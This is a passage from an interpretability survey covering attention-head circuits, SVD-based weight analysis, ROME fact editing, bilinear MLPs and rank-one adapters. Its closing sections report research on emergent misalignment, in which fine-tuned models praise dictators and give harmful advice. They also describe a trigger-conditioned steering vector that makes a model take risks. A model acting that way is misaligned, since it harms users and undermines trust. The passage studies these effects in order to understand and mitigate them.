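3. The information changes the query of a mover head, which then attends less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copies "Mary" to the output.

The second step is V-composition and the third is Q-composition. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so mover head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked whether these connections are visible in the weights. When they scored whole matrices, pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each OV matrix into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately. In inhibition head 8.6, one term's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's terms. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two.

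To test these terms, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the dominant term from a single inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, although the effect was small for head 7.3. When they instead kept only one term in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 for terms chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 for those with the largest singular values. A term's connection to the later head was therefore a far better guide to its importance than its size.

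They then replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with multiples of its dominant term's write direction. Negative multiples made the mover head attend less to the first name in the sentence, and positive ones made it attend less to the second, whichever name was correct. The direction therefore encodes a position in the text rather than a particular name. Other terms and randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect. Listing the direction's top tokens, the usual way to label an OV direction, would probably not have revealed this.

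Makelov and colleagues have warned that pushing a model along a direction can change its output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the contents of these directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits, and switched its answer in 35% of cases. Directions taken from the weights alone thus came fairly close to a vector optimised for the purpose, which had achieved 111.5% and 45.1%.

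The method depended on knowing the circuit in advance. Merullo and colleagues also used it to look for unknown connections to the mover head, and the strongest came from head 8.3, which seems to attend to words that would fit next, such as "pork" after "I am eating". But when they added a large multiple of head 8.3's write direction, the mover head's attention shifted only slightly on average, and inconsistently between examples. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a connection, but doesn't show what it does.

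### Finding the missing item in a list

If the inhibition directions encode position, they should matter in other tasks too. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects to buy and then repeat all but one in a different order, so the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows.

With three or more objects, changing a single inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then varied three directions together, using different inhibition heads, and recorded where the mover head attended. Each position in the list had its own region in the resulting three-dimensional space. The regions narrowed as the researchers added objects, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

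Setting the three directions to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This is good evidence that the mover head follows the signal. The method can't be used to improve the model at the task, because choosing the region requires knowing the position of the right answer. Crowding of the regions plausibly explains why long lists are hard, though larger models may handle them differently.

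### Which directions does an attention score use?

Composition scores use only the weights, but Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from a particular prompt. They split the attention score between two tokens into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors of the QK matrix. A term is large only if both tokens have a large component along its directions. Braun and colleagues find the same dependence between learned query and key pieces. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and treat the rest as the signal. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three.

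The number of directions a head used depended on its job. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one direction, and inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because it has to check whether two tokens are identical, and a single direction can't distinguish thousands of words.

The surviving directions also help to trace a score back to the earlier heads that contributed to it. When Franco and Crovella measured each earlier head's contribution along all 64 directions, many heads had high values and the known connections didn't stand out. When they used only the selected directions, inhibition head 8.6 stood out clearly. They used this method to trace the circuit backwards over 256 prompts. A filtered version of the result included 69% of the heads in the known circuit, and about half of the heads in the filtered version belonged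 to that circuit.

They then removed the signal for one connection at a time. These edits usually changed the length of the residual-stream vector by less than 1%, but nearly all of those they tested weakened the model's preference for the correct name. Strengthening the signal increased that preference. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the method and reports that people can often describe the signals in a short phrase.

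In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, the singular vectors lined up with the features that the head had to match, which suggests why a few directions might be enough. But the 20 pairs of features all had different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, which helps to keep the singular values apart. If two pairs were equally important, their singular values could tie, and the SVD would no longer separate them. The result is therefore better evidence for features of clearly different importance than for features of similar importance.

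### Learning which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses an optimiser to choose the directions, and includes the MLP layers. It first adds each bias b to its weight matrix W as an extra column, and an entry of 1 to the input x, so that a single matrix product gives Wx + b and the SVD covers both W and b. It then multiplies each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the masks. It penalises large mask values and changes from GPT-2 small's original predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

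The experiments used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and the indirect-object task.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match with the full model | Accuracy (full model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% (79%) |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% (77%) |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |

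The match is good for pronouns, fair for indirect objects and poor for years. On the years task, the masked model often gives a different answer, though that answer can still be correct because many years are later than 1314.

The percentages also overstate how much the selected directions do on their own. In the OV and MLP matrices, Ahmad and colleagues gave the other directions activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, instead of deleting them. Those directions could still signal that a name should come next, so the selected ones only had to supply which name. This shows that a few directions carry the difference between two similar prompts, but not that a few directions can perform the task.

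Ahmad and colleagues also examined directions within single heads. In mover head 9.6, one QK direction gave names an average score of +3.5 and verbs such as "went" −4.4, while another responded mainly to the first token of the text. This suggests that one head has several functions. Some of their other labels for directions are less convincing. They describe a direction in head 10.0 as favouring the indirect object, but it did so in only 54–59% of cases, and guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time.

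The pronoun task shows why a readable direction may still be irrelevant. The strongest OV direction in head 11.7 promotes "her" and "herself", but its average reading was almost the same in prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774). So it couldn't help the model choose the right pronoun, and its mask fell almost to zero.

For the directions whose readings did differ, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each reading with its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". They reached 100% in both cases only after multiplying the singular values by five. The test is much weaker at that strength, because adding enough of any vector that promotes "he" will make the model predict "he". The unamplified result is evidence that the directions affect predictions in prompts about men, and suggests that other parts of the model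 matter more in prompts about women.

### Are the singular directions needed?

Any set of axes for the 64-dimensional space that a head writes to describes the same space. It could be that only this space matters, and that the SVD's particular axes add nothing. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare heads without using individual singular directions or singular values at all. Let the columns of U be any perpendicular axes of length one for the space that the earlier head writes to, and let the columns of Q be such axes for the space that the later head reads. Their measure is

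PK = ‖UᵀQ‖²

Rotating either set of axes within its space leaves PK unchanged. PK is 64 if the heads share every direction, and about 64²/768, or 5.3, for two random spaces in GPT-2 small. If all the singular values were equal, the squared composition score would be proportional to PK.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and checked whether the 36 heads with known roles (out of 144) appeared near the top. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, PK scored 0.395, while the composition score got 0.265, barely better than chance. PK also beat the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Using the space alone therefore improves on the original score, and the singular values seem to make the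 ranking worse by emphasising strong directions that needn't carry the connection.

PK and the singular terms are good at finding different connections. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant singular term between heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, while PK found several strong links. An induction head uses the identity of the previous word, which takes many dimensions to represent. Merullo and colleagues did find two dominant terms from a duplicate-token head to an inhibition head, but the 20 strongest value connections according to PK included none between heads of these types. A connection that uses two dimensions can add at most 2 to PK, so overlaps across more dimensions easily outrank it.

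There is some evidence that the singular directions are special for these narrow connections. If the direction connecting two heads were random within the 64 dimensions that the earlier head writes to, the closest of the 64 singular directions would typically account for only about a tenth of its squared length, and no term would dominate the way Merullo and colleagues observed. The SVD of the earlier head's matrix uses no information about the later head, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

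The evidence from attention scores is less clear. Franco and Crovella compared their selected directions with all 64, and with other singular directions from the same head. Ahmad and colleagues compared their selection with the largest singular directions and with random ones. All of these comparisons used only directions from the SVD. Franco and colleagues used a random rotation as a control, but it kept only the singular values and the rank, so it produced a different QK matrix. Their result shows that the trained matrix fits the model's activations better than a scrambled one, but it does not show whether another way of splitting the same matrix would work equally well.

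A direct test would rotate the head's 64 internal dimensions, which leaves the QK matrix unchanged but splits it into a different set of 64 outer products. One could count how many terms are needed for each of many random rotations and compare the counts with the SVD's. If the SVD needed clearly fewer, its axes would be special. Otherwise, the head's behaviour would depend only on the matrix as a whole, and there would be little support for labelling individual singular directions.

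## Are MLP layers memories built from pairs of vectors?

Each neuron in an MLP layer reads one direction and writes another, with an activation function g in between. If neuron i reads k_i (row i of W_in) and writes v_i (column i of W_out), the layer is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x) = Σ_i g(k_i · x) v_i

The function g acts as a gate between the two directions. Without it, the layer would be (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ)x, where the matrix is a sum of outer products, as in Kohonen's associative memory. Some theorists study this ungated case. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer from Bietti and colleagues in which a single matrix replaces the MLP layer. The matrix is a weighted sum of outer products, each pairing one token's output vector with another token's embedding. The weight is the log-probability that the first token follows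 the second. Because the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, multiplying the matrix by a token's embedding retrieves the weights for that token's possible successors.

The gate g lets the layer compute functions that no sum of outer products can. If two neurons have the same write direction v but opposite read directions, k and −k, their outer products cancel, so without the gate they contribute nothing. With ReLU, they together write |k · x| v. The gate also makes it useful to have more neurons than dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, so without g, 768 outer products could compute the same function as all 3,072. With ReLU, the layer multiplies each input by the sum of the outer products of the neurons that input activates, so it can apply different matrices to different inputs.

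The pairs (k_i, v_i) are not arbitrary in the way that the factors of a matrix are, because g prevents us from mixing neurons. So it is reasonable to ask what each pair does.

### What neurons respond to and what they promote

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each k_i is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and each v_i is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to graduate students, who had to find patterns shared by at least three of the prefixes.

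The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the texts. In the lower layers, a key's texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, which is also evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. And because they saw only the texts that activated each key most strongly, their labels may not describe what a neuron does at ordinary activation levels.

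The link between keys and values was weaker. Geva and colleagues took the text that activated each key most and checked whether its next token was also the top token of the paired value. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Individual neurons usually did not determine the layer's output either. A typical text activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron.

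*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at the value vectors and compared them with random vectors that had similar statistics. Annotators read the top 30 tokens for each sampled vector. In GPT-2 small, they could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept for real values, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. People evidently find some themes even in random lists, but they found clearly more in the lists from real values.

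The same paper found that when a token rose to first place in the prediction, a few strong neurons had usually raised its score. When the leading token lost its place, the strongest neurons had almost no net effect on its score, so it seems to have fallen mainly because other tokens' scores rose.

To test the labels causally, the researchers chose ten value vectors in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high level. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model's general prediction error rose somewhat. Fixing the activations bypasses the keys and amounts to adding a constant vector to the residual stream, so the test supports the labels of the write directions but not the idea that each key and value form a meaningful pair.

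*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than their reputation implies. Whether a layer stores facts in them is a separate question.

### Changing a fact with one outer product

If an MLP layer is a memory, one should be able to overwrite an entry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this, and began by looking for the layers involved in recalling facts. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model:

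1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, with "Seattle".
2. The researchers add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. They keep the noise but restore some internal vectors from the first run, and measure how far the answer recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten neighbouring middle layers recovered 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs at that token recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

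Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only one middle layer's W_out matrix, called W below. Unlike Geva's keys, a ROME key is the whole vector of neuron activations, g(W_in x), so a single fact can involve many neurons.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging these activations at the subject's last token, with various short random texts placed before the subject. It then searches for a value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.

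The remaining step is to find a matrix Ŵ that sends k\* to v\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and those of V their values. We want to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The original matrix W is the best solution without the constraint, so it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. We can assume this for any W by taking the old values to be whatever W currently returns. The constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

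ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. If C is invertible, then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Substituting Ŵ into the constraint gives the formula for Λ. The edit is a single outer product. Its write direction is the difference between the desired output and W's current output, and its read direction is C⁻¹k\*.

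Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the read direction away from directions common among the old keys. Suppose the old keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the new key is (1, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the read direction, scaled to give 1 on the new key, is (0.2, 0.8). It gives 0.4 and 0.8 on the old keys, so the squared disturbance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Reading along the new key, with (0.5, 0.5), would give 1 and 0.5, for a squared disturbance of 1.25. The associative memory needed the same kind of correction to avoid interference. In practice, Meng and colleagues estimate C by running the model on Wikipedia text.

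The edit has rank one because it only has to set the matrix's output for one input, and a single outer product is enough to do that for any matrix. Evidence about how language models store facts therefore has to come from how the edited model behaves, not from the form of the edit.

Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they wrote for the test. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one, first on the edited prompt and then on rephrasings. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

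| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of the methods tested, only ROME did well on all three measures. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in the same field as before. The edits worked in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle.

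*ALOE* (2026) divides editing into a write problem, what to add, and an address problem, which internal states should receive it. In ROME, the key is the address and v\* is what the edit writes. The address is coarse because, when the subject comes first in a prompt, the model computes the key before processing the rest of the prompt. The edit therefore writes the same vector whether the question is about the Space Needle's location or its height, and v\* alone must change the location without changing anything else. This may be one reason why, as *ALOE* notes, edits often disturb other facts about the same subject.

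### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best when made in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Causal tracing had identified the same location, and they took the match as evidence that the facts were stored there. But both results were averages over many facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Edits to a layer worked no better when tracing located the fact in that layer, although they should have if editing overwrites a stored fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result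 raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation in success to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and another dataset. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where knowing the location ought to help more. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

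They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override information the model gathers in others. On this view, causal tracing may still correctly show where the information is, but it doesn't show where to edit the model.

A similar caution applies to attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 heads, out of 1,024, that an earlier method had linked to truthful answers. Changing these heads with that method's intervention worked much better than changing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set, random heads did about as well. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as fine-tuning across the whole model.

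ROME's equation Ŵk\* = v\* holds whatever W contained before the edit, even if W contained nothing about the Space Needle. The experiments show that later layers can turn a vector written at the subject's last token into a new answer, and that the key identifies the subject in many sentences. Neither finding implies that W held the old answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise describes it as an illusion to infer from ROME's success that the edited layer stores the fact.

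Recent work suggests that the old answer often survives an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to undo many different edits by setting selected entries of the edited matrix to zero. In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the entries made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the ROME edits that weren't used to train the mask. The figures for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 were 79% and 68%. A shared mask can't contain the answers to all these unseen questions, so the model must still have contained them. But the test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, and the mask might work less well on other relations.

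Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit succeeds by writing such a strong signal that later attention heads attend mostly to it rather than to the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, while the original model had given the true answers only 0.045. The contrast was much weaker in Llama 3.2, so the explanation may not apply equally to every model.

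An edit that suppresses a fact may not change the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly, but only 12.5% of questions that required combining the new fact with another.

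### What happens after thousands of edits?

Each ROME edit adds another outer product to the same matrix. Its read direction overlaps slightly with the keys of other facts, so small disturbances can build up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this with sequences of 1,000 edits, never editing the same subject twice, so that the new facts could not contradict each other. The damage was a gradual loss followed by a sudden collapse.

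The collapse was at least partly due to a bug in ROME's original code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that a single edit could change the matrix enormously and disable the model immediately. With a corrected implementation, the changes were orders of magnitude smaller, and GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits. Some failed edits may therefore reflect the editing code rather than how the model stores knowledge.

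MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads edits over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but it too damages the model when applied repeatedly. The more recent AlphaEdit (2025) restricts the read directions of its edits. It collects keys for the knowledge it should preserve, finds the directions in which those keys have substantial size, and edits only along the remaining directions, as *FisherEdit* (2026) explains. An edit whose read directions are perpendicular to an old key doesn't change the output for that key.

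This guarantee requires the remaining directions to be exactly free. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit estimates them from a limited sample of keys, so the protection is approximate. Keys from sufficiently varied text would probably span every direction, leaving none free, and every edit would then disturb something.

*BetaEdit* (2026) finds that this imperfect protection leads to catastrophic failure over long sequences of edits. It adds a penalty for changing the model's outputs on old keys, takes earlier edits into account, and reports that the edits and the model's general abilities survive 10,000 edits, where earlier methods typically collapse. So one can add many outer products to a model's matrices if one controls their interference. This makes the associative-memory picture useful for editing models, but it doesn't show how the model stored its original facts.

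### Removing the gate

Editing avoids the problem of the gate by working only on W_out, after g has acted. Another approach is to build models whose MLP layers have no activation function but are still nonlinear. In many current models, as we saw, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input, (l · x) σ(r · x), where σ is an activation function. A bilinear layer drops σ:

(l · x)(r · x) = xᵀ(l rᵀ)x

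Here the outer product l rᵀ scores x against itself instead of turning one vector into another. A QK matrix scores one token against another in the same way.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to analyse a layer directly from its weights. Choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises the logit for a particular answer. If neuron a has the write direction p_a, the layer's output along u is

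xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a (u · p_a) l_a r_aᵀ

Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose leaves xᵀQx unchanged, so we can take Q to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix is a sum of terms λ e eᵀ with perpendicular unit vectors e, called eigenvectors, and numbers λ, called eigenvalues. The output becomes

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

For example, a neuron that multiplies the two entries of x outputs x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so it has an eigenvector along (1, 1) with a positive eigenvalue and one along (1, −1) with a negative eigenvalue. If only one entry is non-zero, the two terms cancel. This lets the layer respond only when two features occur together, which no linear map can do.

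Squaring has a drawback, because e and −e give the same result. An SVD term gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, but an eigenvector term gives the same output for both, so one eigenvector can detect two different patterns. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found an eigenvector for the digit 1 that combined strokes with different slopes.

### Readable eigenvectors in images and text

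Eigenvectors are easy to inspect in image models because one can display them as pictures. In small bilinear models trained to recognise handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors looked like whole digits or characteristic strokes. The earlier paper found that keeping only ten per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across separate training runs of models of the same size, with cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, which is the kind of replication Eckart and Young had asked for.

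Pearce and colleagues also tried a harder test with a known answer. It came from an interpretability challenge in which the task was to work out a classifier's rule. The classifier accepted images that resembled either a hidden picture of a 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same rule, and its weights had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the hidden picture. This is strong evidence that the method can recover a real computation, though the rule suits the method unusually well because an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its opposite.

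They also tested the digit eigenvectors causally by using them to design patterns that make the model misread an image. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did. Because the eigenvectors for different digits overlap, the researchers had to correct for the overlap before using them, as with the keys of an associative memory.

Language models are harder because a middle layer has no obvious output directions to choose. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on text, which studying weights was meant to avoid. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, they found a feature that reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". It responds very little unless the input contains both a negation feature and a sentiment feature. Two eigenvectors dominate its matrix Q, and an approximation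 using only these two had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers say they picked this example by hand.

They then looked at many features in three models with 6 to 16 layers. For most features, an approximation with two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the activation, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for a little over half of the variation, so the approximation is rough. The correlation also depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. The low rank may therefore depend as much on the choice of directions as on the layer.

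### From pairs of vectors to triples

An outer product has one read direction and one write direction. A bilinear neuron has two read directions, l and r, and one write direction, p, so describing it takes three vectors. Its weights form a three-way table of numbers, or third-order tensor, whose entry for output o and inputs i and j is p_o l_i r_j. The layer's tensor is the sum of its neurons' tensors.

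With 768 dimensions, the full table would have about 453 million entries, while the vectors of 3,072 neurons contain about 7 million numbers. Choosing an output direction u reduces the table to the matrix Q, which is why pairs of vectors reappear in the analysis. The eigenvectors of one Q are perpendicular to each other but can overlap with those of another Q, so they don't divide the layer into one common set of parts. Pearce and colleagues expect that requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular will make them harder to interpret when many of them matter, and suggest learning a sparse decomposition of the full table instead.

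This analysis is also harder to apply to several layers. In a model made only of bilinear MLP layers, one can treat each eigenvector as the output direction for the layer before it and repeat the procedure, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. A real language model also has attention layers between the MLP layers.

Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse than the common gated design, at least in small models. A six-layer language model with bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.337. With the gated design, the loss was 1.321 after the same amount of data and 1.336 after the same training time. Existing models can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on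 the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But conversion changes the model, so the converted model's eigenvectors don't necessarily explain how the original worked.

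## What do rank-one changes made in fine-tuning reveal?

ROME uses a formula to compute the outer product that changes a fact. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, can also produce one. The method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. The paper's hypothesis was that the changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank", so a small r should be enough. Implementations also multiply BA by a fixed number, which we can absorb into B.

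At r = 1, B is a single column u and A is a single row vᵀ, so the whole change to W is one outer product. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 adjustable numbers, while W has 26 million. An analyst doesn't have to choose among factorisations at rank one, but a second training run could still find a different pair of vectors.

### A steering vector with variable strength

The adapted matrix gives

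W′x = Wx + (v·x)u

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the simplest version they add the same vector at every token, which *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likens to training only a bias. A rank-one adapter instead adds a multiple of u, and the multiple depends on the token and can be negative. To compare the two, let μ be the average input and d the difference between x and μ. Then

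(v·x)u = (v·μ)u + (v·d)u

The term (v·μ)u is a constant steering vector, and (v·d)u is the part that varies. If v·d is always small compared with v·μ, the adapter is close to a constant steering vector. The comparison to a steering vector is most direct for matrices that write to the residual stream. It is less direct for an adapter on W_in, which acts before the activation function, or on W_Q, which changes where a head attends.

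Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters with a rank above one can also behave like steering vectors. They studied models that draw general conclusions from scattered training examples. For instance, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios may also describe itself as risk-seeking. They trained a rank-64 adapter on one MLP output matrix of Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter mostly used one direction, although its rank allowed 64 independent ones.

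This result doesn't show whether the strength has to vary. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained constant vectors from scratch, and these did as well as the adapters or better on every task where the adapters generalised. In two kinds of task, though, the researchers themselves supplied the condition by adding the vector only at a codename, such as "City 12345" for a real city.

They also trained a constant vector c to make the model take risks only when a trigger was present, and added it to the last token of every prompt. It worked on new examples of the kind used in training, even though c was the same with or without the trigger. Attention could explain this. Adding c to the last token's vector adds cᵀW_QK x_j, apart from scaling, to its attention score for token j, so c can make a later head attend to the trigger whenever there is one. Restoring the original model's queries removed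 the effect, which supports this explanation.

Constant vectors also work well in mathematics. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and got improvements similar to those from training all the weights. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. But a higher rank isn't reliably better. In one of four comparisons in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), average accuracy was 78.8% at rank one, 84.2% at rank four and 79.0% at rank eight.

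### Misalignment from a single adapter

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depended strongly on the questions, with 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

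Turner and colleagues then showed that a single rank-one adapter, which adds one outer product to the model, is enough to make it give harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters. They froze all the original weights and trained one such adapter on risky financial advice.

Other parts of the original account did not replicate. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training, with an abrupt turn in the adapter's vectors. Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's movement in the five steps before each point with its movement in the five steps after. They saw one spike, around step 200, but it didn't match the changes in behaviour. They also found at first that 40 examples of good advice removed the misalignment and kept it from returning. But the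 good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

The measurements are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, even for the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also describes the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

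### Do separate runs learn the same direction?

For each of several misaligned models, Soligo and colleagues computed a direction in the residual stream from differences in average activations. According to Nadaf, the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one such direction throughout a model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with different adapters reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. All these models started from the same checkpoint, so we can't infer that unrelated language models share the direction.

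Later layers seem to turn what the rank-one adapter writes into this shared direction. The adapter writes little of that direction itself. The cosine similarity between its output and the shared direction was only 0.04, compared with about 0.014 for a typical pair of random directions in 5,120 dimensions. Removing the shared direction from the adapter's update lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. By layer 40, the downstream changes had a cosine similarity of 0.42 with the shared direction.

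Even when the whole change is one outer product, its write direction may not reveal what it does. Projecting that direction onto the vocabulary could easily miss the effect, as with other directions in early and middle layers. Different write directions can also have similar effects. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for the same task from several random starting points and got vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. Different weights in two runs are therefore weak evidence that the runs learned different behaviour.

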